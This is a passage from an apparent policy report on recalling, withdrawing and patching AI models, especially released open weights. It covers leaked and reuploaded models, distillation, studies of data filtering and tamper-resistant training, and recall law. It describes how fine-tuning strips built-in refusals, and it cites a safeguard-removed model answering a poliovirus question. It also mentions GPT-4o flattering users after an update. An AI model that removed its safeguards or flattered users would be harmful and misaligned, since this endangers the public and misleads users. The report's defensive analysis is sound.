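Attachment is less of a problem with most recalled goods because the owner gets an equivalent product back. For example, someone whose car has a new air bag can drive it as before. OpenAI could offer GPT-4o's users a more capable model, but not one they recognised as the same.

### Notice and preserved weights

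Developers usually give notice when they retire a model for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of running it. Anthropic's policy is to give customers at least 60 days' notice. Companies that resell models set their own retirement dates. On 31 July 2026, for example, GitHub (2026) announced that it would drop six models from Copilot on 1 September and named a replacement for each. It let individual subscribers on annual plans keep one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

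None of these promises can apply to an emergency. If people are using a model to carry out attacks, 60 days' notice would let them continue for 60 more days. Customers can plan around a retirement date, but they also need a fallback in case the provider withdraws a model without notice.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included users' attachment to older models and the value of studying them. A preserved model may still be unavailable to users. Storing the weights is cheap, but answering requests requires keeping suitable computers running, and that cost grows with each model the company offers.

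A developer that keeps a model's weights can reverse a mistaken withdrawal. The most drastic option in O'Brien and colleagues' framework is to destroy the model. If the June order had required Anthropic to do that to Fable 5, lifting the order 18 days later would not have brought the model back. But preserved weights can be stolen. Destroying a model that is too dangerous ever to run again might be worth the permanent loss, if the developer can find and delete every backup.

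### What survives a withdrawal

Withdrawal stops people from using the operator's copies of a model, but not copies that have been leaked or stolen. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed version of one of the company's older models, which an employee of an early customer had leaked. By then people had downloaded it, so Mistral could no longer withdraw it. The model wasn't especially dangerous, and it was leaked rather than taken in a break-in, but stolen weights would be just as hard to get back.

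Other developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they collect many of its answers and train another model to imitate them. Stanford researchers built a model called Alpaca this way in March 2023. They used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500, then trained a small model from Meta on them. OpenAI switched off text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but the examples are still available and anyone can train a new model on them.

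Distilled copies are usually worse than the original. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style much better than its factual accuracy. A stronger starting model and more examples could narrow the gap, so the reported suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos would matter if true. Semafor mentions distillation only as something China could attempt, and there is no public evidence that anyone copied Mythos this way.

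Users also keep the answers they have already received. Amazon's researchers still had their report and scripts after Fable 5 went offline, and Moussouris could read the report while the model was unavailable. An attacker who had obtained a working exploit in those three days could have kept using it.

Anthropic could at least look for such people, because it keeps Fable 5's requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect misuse. It could then warn a likely victim or pass the evidence to the police. But GitHub said that Anthropic had agreed to keep no such data for the other Claude models in Copilot. Customers value that privacy, but after a withdrawal it may be impossible to find out who received a dangerous answer.

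Answers that look harmless can also cause problems after a model is withdrawn. Software that programmers wrote with Fable 5 before its suspension kept running afterwards. If a model had been adding security holes to its code, withdrawing it would prevent new holes but leave the existing ones in place. The owners of each program would then have to find and patch them, as software owners had to with Log4j.

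## Can released model weights be recalled?

A developer can take released weights off the websites that offer them, but it can't retrieve or disable the copies people have already downloaded. Anthropic could cut off access to Fable 5 in under five hours because the weights had stayed on computers that it or its cloud partners ran. Companies have tried to withdraw downloadable models at least six times since 2023, and each time other people went on offering copies. Removing a model from a hosting site still makes it harder to find. How much this helps depends on whether the harm grows with the number of users or could come from a single copy.

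### Where the six steps fail

Anyone can test a model once its weights are published. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, this makes it more likely, though not certain, that somebody will find a flaw. But the developer can't monitor how the model is used, so it may learn of misuse only from a victim, a journalist or a researcher.

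Each holder then has to decide whether to act. A car owner who responds to a recall gets a safer car at no charge, but someone who deletes a faulty model loses a tool that may have worked well for them and gets nothing in return unless the developer offers a better version.

Exact copies of the file are easy to identify because they all have the same hash, the short code that devices use to check an update. A hosting site can search its own storage for that hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash. Nobody has a list of the computers that hold the file, and even a developer that screens applicants doesn't know whom the approved applicants gave it to.

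Derivative models make the search even harder. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project page for a text-to-speech model, warns that the model inherits any errors in Qwen2.5, the model Microsoft built it from. If Alibaba, Qwen's developer, wanted to recall Qwen2.5, someone would also have to trace VibeVoice and everything built from it. The FDA's traceability rule will require food processors to record such links for listed foods. People who adapt a model often name the original, as Microsoft did, but they can leave it out.

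Holders are hard to reach because a downloaded model has no update channel. The weights are a list of numbers and contain no code to check for a new version, and the program that runs them doesn't have to contact the developer. The developer can post a notice, but holders may not read it. The remedy is to delete the file, which takes seconds, but no one can verify that a holder has done so and kept no backup.

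Some developers give up control of even the original download. According to NTIA, Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, where users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. Once enough people had the file, downloads could have continued even if Mistral had switched off its own computers.

A high completion rate is therefore worth less for weights than for cars. Suppose a maker recalls a million cars and dealers repair 62 percent, leaving 380,000 faulty. If owners scrap a tenth of those each year, about 132,000 remain after ten years. Now suppose 10,000 people download a dangerous model and 90 percent of them delete it when the developer asks, leaving 1,000 copies. If each remaining holder gives a copy to one new person a year and nobody else deletes theirs, the number of copies doubles every year. It passes the number of faulty cars in the eighth year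 and reaches about a million after ten.

Yearly doubling is an extreme assumption. Most people who download a model probably never share it, and many delete it to free up space. The number of copies falls when people delete more than they make, but it can rise again as long as one copy exists.

### Six attempted withdrawals

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Users soon put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face too, and Meta asked for it to be taken down.

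In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta complained about a script on GitHub that downloaded the weights. By then the script was part of a network of 403 repositories, or project folders, and GitHub acted against all of them at once. But the notice did not affect the people sharing the weights over BitTorrent.

Eleven days later somebody disputed Meta's claim in a *DMCA Counter Notification via Email* (2023), arguing that LLaMA couldn't be copyrighted. In June two US senators complained that the model was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The leak mattered less after July, when Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for general download.

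Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers in Asia released in April 2024. They deleted it after a few hours because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. One copy, from the user amazingvince, was named *Not-WizardLM-2-7B*.

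A hosting company, OctoAI, had also begun to offer the largest version, which Microsoft had made by further training one of Mistral's models. According to OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, it was labelled "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so someone searching for the withdrawn model by name might have missed it. The researchers had skipped a test rather than found a problem, so the copies may have been harmless. But if the test had revealed a serious danger, withdrawing the model within a few hours would still have been too late.

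The company Runway took down the original page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost two years after the model became available, according to *Stable Diffusion v1.5* by ZXC172, one of several users who have uploaded the model again. The removal happened in August 2024, according to a warning from muhammad-mujtaba-ai in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*. A replacement page was up on Hugging Face by 7 September.

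The removal caused some trouble for users. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, aki0327 asked for help because a program needed the model and the page showed only an error. The answer was a link to the replacement, which had the same content, so this user needed only one forum post to find the model again.

The replacement had 2.98 million monthly downloads in January 2025 (Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*), and the company DeepInfra still listed the model for use on its own servers that September (DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5*). These figures show that the removal didn't come close to ending the model's use. They don't show whether it reduced use, which would require a count from before August 2024. Downloads also don't equal users, because a program that fetches the model every time it starts can add thousands to the count.

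The site Civitai tried a much larger withdrawal in 2025. It hosted many small models made to produce images of particular real people, mostly female celebrities, and users had made pornography with them without those people's consent. After pressure from payment companies, Civitai announced in May that it would ban such models. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that it had deleted at least 50,000 of them.

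Users had organised to save models from deletion. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a chat group with hundreds of members and a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches. The new pages had names such as "Test model", so nobody could find a celebrity's model by searching for her name. The archivists built a website where users could look up a deleted model by its old name, address or hash and get a link to the copy.

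The 5,000 copies that 404 Media found are about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted. Some of the rest must survive on people's computers or on other sites, so the withdrawal was less complete than that fraction suggests. Still, a casual user now has to know about the archive to find the models. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it removed their models, which left the archivists time to copy them.

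VibeVoice comes closest to a safety recall, because Microsoft acted after learning that people were misusing it. The model can imitate a person's voice from a short recording and produce long conversations between several speakers. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025. On 5 September, Microsoft wrote that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code. It also withdrew the weights of the larger version, but *VibeVoice-TTS*, a copy of the documentation, still links to the smaller version.

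Users put the larger version back online almost immediately. AEmotion Studio, a software project that hosts a copy, says on its *VibeVoice* page that another user uploaded the full release on 4 September. AEmotion Studio copied the weights from that user and the missing code from a third source, so deleting any one of these pages would not remove the model.

Others have since adapted the larger version to run in more programs. A compressed version from *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp* took about nine seconds to produce 52 seconds of speech on a single consumer graphics card, according to the user who made it. There are no figures for how many people use these copies or how many use them to impersonate someone.

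AEmotion Studio's page also shows how a safeguard can stop working when a model is copied. On it, the studio lists three of Microsoft's measures against misuse, including a log of users' requests, and claims that they are part of the released weights. This can't be true of the log, because Microsoft can record requests sent to its own servers but not those made to a copy of the weights on someone's home computer.

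The most recent case is Mage-Flow, an image model that Microsoft released on 22 July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). It had disappeared from Hugging Face by about the end of the month. In *Mage-Flow*, the user M-vdBerg offers what they describe as an exact copy, downloaded around 30 July, with hashes so that others can check the files. Comfy Org's *Mage-Flow* contains a version repackaged for its popular image program. Microsoft's reason for removing the model isn't clear, so there may have been no fault to correct.

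M-vdBerg promises to delete the copy if anyone with rights to the model asks. Microsoft may find it hard to insist on deletion, since it released both Mage-Flow and VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files. Meta had at least an arguable copyright claim over LLaMA, because it had never given the public permission to share the model. A developer that wants the right to demand deletion would have to reserve it before release, and many users would then choose a different model.

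These six cases probably make withdrawal look less effective than it is. If a developer deletes an obscure model and nobody has kept a copy, the model is gone and few people will write about it. GitHub told NTIA that most public material on the internet is obscure, so how widely a model spreads depends on whether popular sites help people find it. Still, the six cases show that a developer can't count on obscurity once a model has attracted attention.

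### Harm from use and harm from one copy

For an ordinary defect, the harm is roughly proportional to use. Suppose a medical model gives a million answers a day, and 1 in every 10,000 contains a dangerously wrong dose, which makes 100 dangerous answers a day. If delisting the model persuades or forces 90 percent of users to switch to a sound one, the number falls to 10. The withdrawal has then prevented most of the harm, as a car recall with a 90 percent completion rate would.

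Most of these users would also want to switch. A clinic has no reason to keep a model that recommends the wrong dose for patients, so a public warning may be enough if it reaches the clinic.

Delisting helps much less if one person with the model could cause a disaster, for example by using it to make a pathogen. Let *m* be the number of people who want the model for this purpose, and *q* the chance that each of them finds a copy after the delisting. If their searches are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

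1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

This is also the formula for the chance that a trial group will reveal a faulty update, but here a larger number is worse.

| People looking for the model | Each has a 50% chance | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 88% | 18% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 87% |

If 20 people want the model and delisting stops nine out of ten of them on average, the chance that at least one gets it is still 88 percent. If only one person wanted it, the same delisting would cut the risk by nine tenths. This calculation assumes that people search independently. If the first person to find a copy posts a link for the others, many more people could get the model.

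To cause a disaster, an attacker needs skill, materials and time as well as the model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked an open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't report whether the instructions would have worked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if developers release the weights.

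Deliberate misuse doesn't always fall into the second category. Each person who makes a sexual image of a classmate harms someone, so the total harm depends on how many people use the model. Many of them would not join a chat group or learn to search by hash to find a deleted model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers removal from hosting sites a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but not for motivated ones. Civitai's deletions could therefore have prevented a lot of harm even though thousands of the models survived.

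### What limits the remaining copies

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, would ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, and he argues that such a ban could be enforced. In his view, anyone who wanted a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on computers rented from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law can reach all of these. He compares the objection that only bad actors would keep the models to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments have banned guns anyway, and he believes this has made people much safer.

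The comparison with guns is weak in one respect, because a gun is harder to copy and send across a border than a file. MacCarthy also mentions laws against images of child abuse, which are a better match because the images are files too. Banning them hasn't removed them from the internet, but reputable companies refuse to host them and most people never come across them. A ban on a dangerous model could have a similar effect, which would greatly reduce casual misuse but might not stop a small group determined to get the model.

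MacCarthy overstates how much people depend on large companies. LLaMA spread by BitTorrent, and the compressed version of VibeVoice runs on home computers. He accepts that US law can't easily reach foreign companies and computers, and proposes working with China and other countries to address this. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom he quotes for the opposing view, expects that "bad actors abroad would simply download" the weights.

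His argument is stronger for very large models, because few people own the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised chips, costing $200,000 in total, and that the chips for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, cost $256,000. Neither figure includes the servers. Most users would therefore rent computers from a cloud company, which a court or regulator can order to stop running the model. For the same reason, NTIA expects takedown requests to work better against large or heavily used models.

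The $200,000 cost still wouldn't stop a government, and a well-funded criminal group could raise it too. A cloud company also doesn't automatically know which model a customer is running. To enforce a ban, it would have to inspect customers' work, and many customers run their own model to keep that work private.

Compression and distillation can also make a model cheaper to run. Solaiman and colleagues point out that small models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model can run on a personal computer. But the high cost of running the full model still offers some protection if only that model has the dangerous ability.

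The number of copies in use should also fall as a model ages, because people move to better ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. A model withdrawn today will therefore soon have open rivals that do ordinary tasks better, and someone who wants to summarise documents, for example, will have little reason to look for the withdrawn one.

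Users can be slow to move to newer models, however. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022 and is several generations out of date, yet monthly downloads of the replacement copy rose to 3.77 million in April 2025, according to Hugging Face. By November they had fallen to 2.36 million, a drop of 37 percent in about six months. At that rate, they would take about another six years to fall below 10,000 a month. People had built many tools and smaller models around this version, which gives them a reason to stay with it.

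A decline in a model's use gives less protection against a disaster that needs only one copy. A model file with a working recipe for a pathogen is as dangerous ten years after release as on the first day, unless vaccines or other defences have improved. Attackers may abandon it for a newer model, but only if the newer one is at least as useful to them.

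## Can released model weights be patched?

A developer can correct released weights only by publishing a new file, and the correction reaches only the holders who choose to install it. When GPT-4o began to flatter users in April 2025, OpenAI could restore the earlier version for everyone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Some researchers therefore try to build protection into the weights before release. So far their methods make misuse harder, but determined holders can still get around them. Local copies also have advantages, since holders can repair a model themselves and don't have to accept a bad update.

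### A new file for every holder

Suppose a medical model recommends wrong doses, and its developer retrains it and publishes version 1.1. A clinic that runs version 1.0 has to hear about the new version, download it, test it and switch over. The download can be large. For example, 70 billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 gigabytes. If the clinic has trained the old version further on its own notes, it also has to repeat that training on the new one.

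Some programs download their model by name from a hosting site each time they start, so they may pick up a corrected file automatically if the developer publishes it under the same name. But a careful clinic will have set its program to use one exact version, to avoid running an untested model, so it won't get the correction automatically.

Nobody can force the users of open-source software to update either, yet fixes spread fairly well. Dries Buytaert's essay *Responsibility follows control* describes how this works for Drupal, the website software he founded. When someone privately reports a security hole, Drupal's security team keeps it secret while programmers prepare a fix. The team then releases the fix, publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. Many programmers also use package managers, which install a program together with the components it needs. These tools can typically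 list outdated components and fetch the newer versions with one command.

Released models have only some of the tools that software has for tracking known faults. Hosting sites keep earlier versions and hashes, and a developer can post a warning on the model's page. The owner of a Drupal site can look up whether their version has a known security hole, but there is no widely used register where a clinic could check whether its model is known to get doses wrong.

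Outsiders also find it harder to contribute repairs. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can send the maintainers a few corrected lines to read, test and merge, but nobody can read a changed list of weights like that. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, argue that people who have the weights but not the training data can only adjust a model and must go back to its developer for deeper fixes, much as they would with a hosted model. Their example is a chatbot that overuses the word "delve". Outsiders can guess which training texts caused the overuse, but they can't check.

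The argument is strongest for faults that come from the training data. People who hold the weights can often correct a model's tone or teach it a missing subject without the original data, and they publish many adapted models. Some research groups also publish their training data, which removes one obstacle, but a new training run is still expensive.

### How quickly do users change versions?

Nobody seems to publish a count of how many holders replace a faulty model with a corrected one, but download figures show that new models can spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

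Download counts don't show how many people have stopped using an old version. Someone who downloaded a model in 2023 and still runs it every day doesn't appear in any later count. New models also don't always displace old ones; people still use Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example.

People who have a model's weights may quickly download a new version that writes better code, and so receive any safety fix included in it. Many of them have little reason to download a version whose only change is that it refuses more requests.

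### Derivative models

A derivative model is a separate file, so correcting its parent doesn't change the derivative. If the parent's weights are *W* and someone changes them by *D* through further training, the derivative's weights are *W* + *D*. They remain *W* + *D* even after the developer applies a correction *C* to the parent and publishes *W* + *C*.

If the two models have the same structure, the derivative's maker could try adding the correction to get *W* + *D* + *C*. This sometimes works, but the developer tested *C* only on the original parent. *D* may cancel part of the correction, or the two changes together may damage something else. It is safer to repeat the further training on the corrected parent and test the result. If the maker distributed *D* as a small add-on file, as many do, holders can more easily update by applying it to the new parent, but they still need to test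 the combination.

A fix reaches a smaller share of models with each generation of derivatives. Suppose a model has 100 derivatives, each with five derivatives of its own, and 60 percent of makers adopt a fix once the model they built on has it. The fix then reaches 60 models in the first generation and 180 in the second (60 × 5 × 0.6), for a total of 240, or 40 percent of the 600 derivatives. The people who use those 240 models still have to download the new files.

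Further training can also create faults that the parent model doesn't have. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, and standard tests often missed the change. A company that trains a model on its own customer emails may therefore need a correction that nobody else needs.

A developer has to find the makers of derivatives before it can warn them. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. Uploaders can name the parent model on a model's page, but researchers have also looked for methods that don't rely on uploaders' honesty. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Horwitz and others that reconstructed models' family trees from the weights alone. They also describe tests by two other teams for whether two models come from independent training runs.

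A developer can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the model. If the program that generates the text adds the watermark, users can switch it off. A pattern in the weights is harder to remove, but researchers still struggle to make one that is both durable and unnoticeable.

These methods could help trace publicly shared models, roughly as lot codes help trace food, but they can't find private copies. Comparing weights would probably also miss a distilled model, which has its own weights.

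### Why built-in refusals don't last

Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove these refusals by training the model further. This is possible because safety training often adds only a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models are versions adapted specifically to disable the safeguards.

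If version 1.1 of a model differs from version 1.0 only in refusing to give poison recipes, someone who wants a recipe can keep the old version or undo the change in the new one. The patch can still protect people who aren't trying to get around it, such as a child who asks a dangerous question out of curiosity. Filters are even weaker, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

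### Filtering the training data

A model that never learned how to make a pathogen has no hidden knowledge for someone to bring back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers could achieve this by removing dangerous texts before training. (This is a different O'Brien from the co-author of the deployment-corrections framework.)

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Before training, they searched the documents for technical terms related to biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. In another version, they used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent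 of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with questions on biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the standard test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a format in which the model couldn't compare the choices. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

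The filtered models also withstood attempts to teach them the missing material, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is over ten times more than models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on unrelated text quickly undid those added safeguards, but it didn't give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens isn't very much. It is about 0.05 percent of the models' original training data, and someone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands. They suggest that collecting good data might be a bigger obstacle, since the test questions and texts they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle collecting the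 data is, and that the training itself may cost only tens of dollars.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Safeguards added after training helped, but no combination the team tried withstood further training and supplied documents when both were used together. A legitimate vaccine researcher can benefit from this weakness by giving a filtered model the papers it needs.

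Other results have been mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, and that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. Filtering also doesn't reliably prevent behaviour that needs little special knowledge, such as writing insults.

Removing whole documents from training data discards useful text along with the dangerous parts. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger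 models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than these.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by training models to be bad at medicine. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data.

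| Model size (weights) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Knowledge suppressed after training | Documents filtered and knowledge suppressed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
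| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppressing medical knowledge during training made it about 20 times harder to restore than filtering documents alone did. But restoring it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the roughly 20 billion used to train the model. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

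The table seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because filtering failed after about 0.1 million tokens in the table but lasted for 300 million in that paper. Much of the gap probably exists because the studies measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer expert questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted medical papers. A small model may improve at prediction partly by picking up the papers' vocabulary and style. The models and filters also differed, so neither number measures the strength of filtering in general.

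All three studies used models much smaller than the ones that might help someone make a weapon. Filtering also requires the developer to know in advance what to leave out, so it can't correct a fault that nobody expected, such as a wrong dose.

### Training models to resist tampering

Another approach is to rehearse attacks on the model before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR, which starts by giving a finished model an ordinary safeguard. It then repeatedly simulates a short attack and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would work less well. In simplified form, the training tries to minimise

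*a* × *T* + *b* × *G*

where *T* measures how well the simulated attacks succeed, *G* measures the damage to the model's general abilities, and *a* and *b* set the balance between them. Without *G*, the training could succeed by turning the model into one that produces only nonsense.

The researchers applied TAR to Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, then tried up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On questions related to biological weapons, where guessing would score 25 percent, the unprotected model scored 70.5 percent. The TAR model scored 28.1 percent before the attacks and an average of 35.2 percent after them. The attacks brought models with other safeguards back up to between 61 and 66 percent.

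This protection lowered the model's scores on general knowledge tests by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which many users would notice. TAR also did much less to preserve refusals. After the attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 64 percent of the time with TAR and 72.5 percent with ordinary refusal training. The researchers also found that TAR worked less well against some kinds of attack that it hadn't been trained on.

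Later tests of TAR were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use it, partly because two other teams had found that it withstood further training poorly and made the model's writing less fluent. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including one protected by TAR and four hardened in other ways, and none reliably kept its refusals.

Inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of further training or more, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best result in tests by outsiders is several hundred steps. Inventors can test only the attacks they think of, and an attacker needs only one that works. The *Deep Ignorance* result also comes from the team that built the models, so it deserves some of the same caution.

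### Weights that need permission to run

A developer could keep some control by releasing weights that run only with its permission. For example, it could encrypt the file so that only an approved chip can unlock it, and require the chip to renew its licence every month. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer would stop renewing licences, and every copy would stop working within a month. It could also renew licences only for users who install a corrected version.

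Casper and colleagues discuss three designs that would give the developer control of this kind:

- **Hardware locking** ties the model to particular secure chips. Ordinary software offers precedents, but the special hardware could be too expensive for smaller organisations, and the scheme would have to keep up with constantly changing models and machines.
- **Encrypted computation** lets a computer run a model without decrypting it, while only the developer can prepare the inputs. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, so gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times too large.
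- **Split models** keep some of the weights on the developer's own server. The user's computer has to contact the server for each token it generates. If each exchange takes a twentieth of a second, an answer of 500 tokens takes an extra 25 seconds. If the missing part is small, attackers can also reconstruct it fairly easily.

None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model on their own. Casper and colleagues treat them as possible intermediate steps before a full release and expect the first two to be useful for safety only in niche applications, at best. They give no example of a leading open model released in any of these ways.

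A working lock would also bring back some drawbacks of hosting. The model might not work without internet access, and a failure of the licence server could stop every copy at once. The lock would have to hold on every copy, because if one person extracted the weights, others could copy them as freely as they copied LLaMA.

### The advantages of local control

Holders of released weights also benefit from the developer's inability to withdraw or change their copies remotely. A hospital running its own model would have kept it when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5, and would have received an update like GPT-4o's flattering one only if it had chosen to install it. Buytaert, writing on dri.es, argues that organisations should control their own infrastructure and data instead of depending on a handful of providers.

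Suppose 1,000 clinics use a model to summarise patients' notes, and the developer releases a version that sometimes leaves out allergies. If the model is hosted, all 1,000 may get the fault on the same day. If each clinic runs its own copy and 50 install the new version in the first week, one of them may notice the fault in time to warn the other 950. But if the new version corrects a dangerous fault, all the clinics using a hosted model are safe on the first day, while 950 of those running their own copies are still at risk a week later.

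A clinic with its own copy can also keep using the exact version it has tested for as long as it likes. This matters most when checking a change takes a lot of work, such as when doctors must compare hundreds of summaries with the original notes. But the clinic also keeps any faults in that version.

Holders of the weights don't always have to wait for the developer to fix a fault. They can train the model further, add a filter, change its instructions or change the product around it. According to dri.es, whoever builds a product decides which data and tools the model can use, which actions need a person's approval and whether users can undo them. A clinic whose model sometimes gets doses wrong could quickly block it from filling in prescriptions, without changing the weights.

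Holders of the weights also benefit when outside researchers find faults. Nobel and colleagues compare these researchers with the many programmers who check open-source code. A large bank can hire people to act on the findings, but a small clinic may have nobody who can retrain a model or even tell whether a repair has worked.

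## Who can order a recall, and does that power reach AI models?

US regulators can order companies to recall cars and household goods. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request the recall of a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that doesn't comply. These powers apply to the maker, not to everyone who has the product, so an order to recall released weights wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

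### Cars and household goods

A US car maker that finds a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, notify owners and provide a remedy, which can be a repair, a replacement car or a refund of the price less depreciation. The remedy has to be free only if the first buyer bought the car no more than 15 years before the notice. If the maker won't act, NHTSA can order the recall.

NHTSA can also order a maker to send further notices, and in January 2025 it proposed requiring electronic notices as well as letters. In the Takata recalls it obtained much more through a consent order, an agreement that can include duties beyond those in the law. Dealers may not sell a new car with an open recall, but that ban doesn't generally extend to used cars. An owner can therefore ignore every notice and usually still sell the car unrepaired.

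Makers and sellers of household goods must report a possible substantial hazard to CPSC within 24 hours of learning about it. After a hearing, CPSC can order a firm to repair, replace or refund the product. CPSC rarely issues such orders and negotiates most recalls instead, because a contested case can take years while the product stays in people's homes. If a firm starts a recall within 20 working days of reporting the problem, CPSC's staff don't make a preliminary finding that the product is hazardous. This gives a firm that expects lawsuits a strong incentive to start a recall quickly.

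Since 2008, US law has also banned anyone, including second-hand shops, from selling recalled household products such as cribs. No comparable rule stopped users from reuploading WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it.

### What counts as a recall under the EU AI Act

Three EU laws deal with correcting software or AI after release. The AI Act sets safety rules for AI, the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, and the new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. Their main duties start on different dates.

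| Duty or power | Law | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | AI Act | 2 August 2026 |
| Makers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | AI Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Compensation for harm from defective software | Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
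| High-risk duties for uses such as screening job applicants | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Makers must provide security updates | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the two dates for high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

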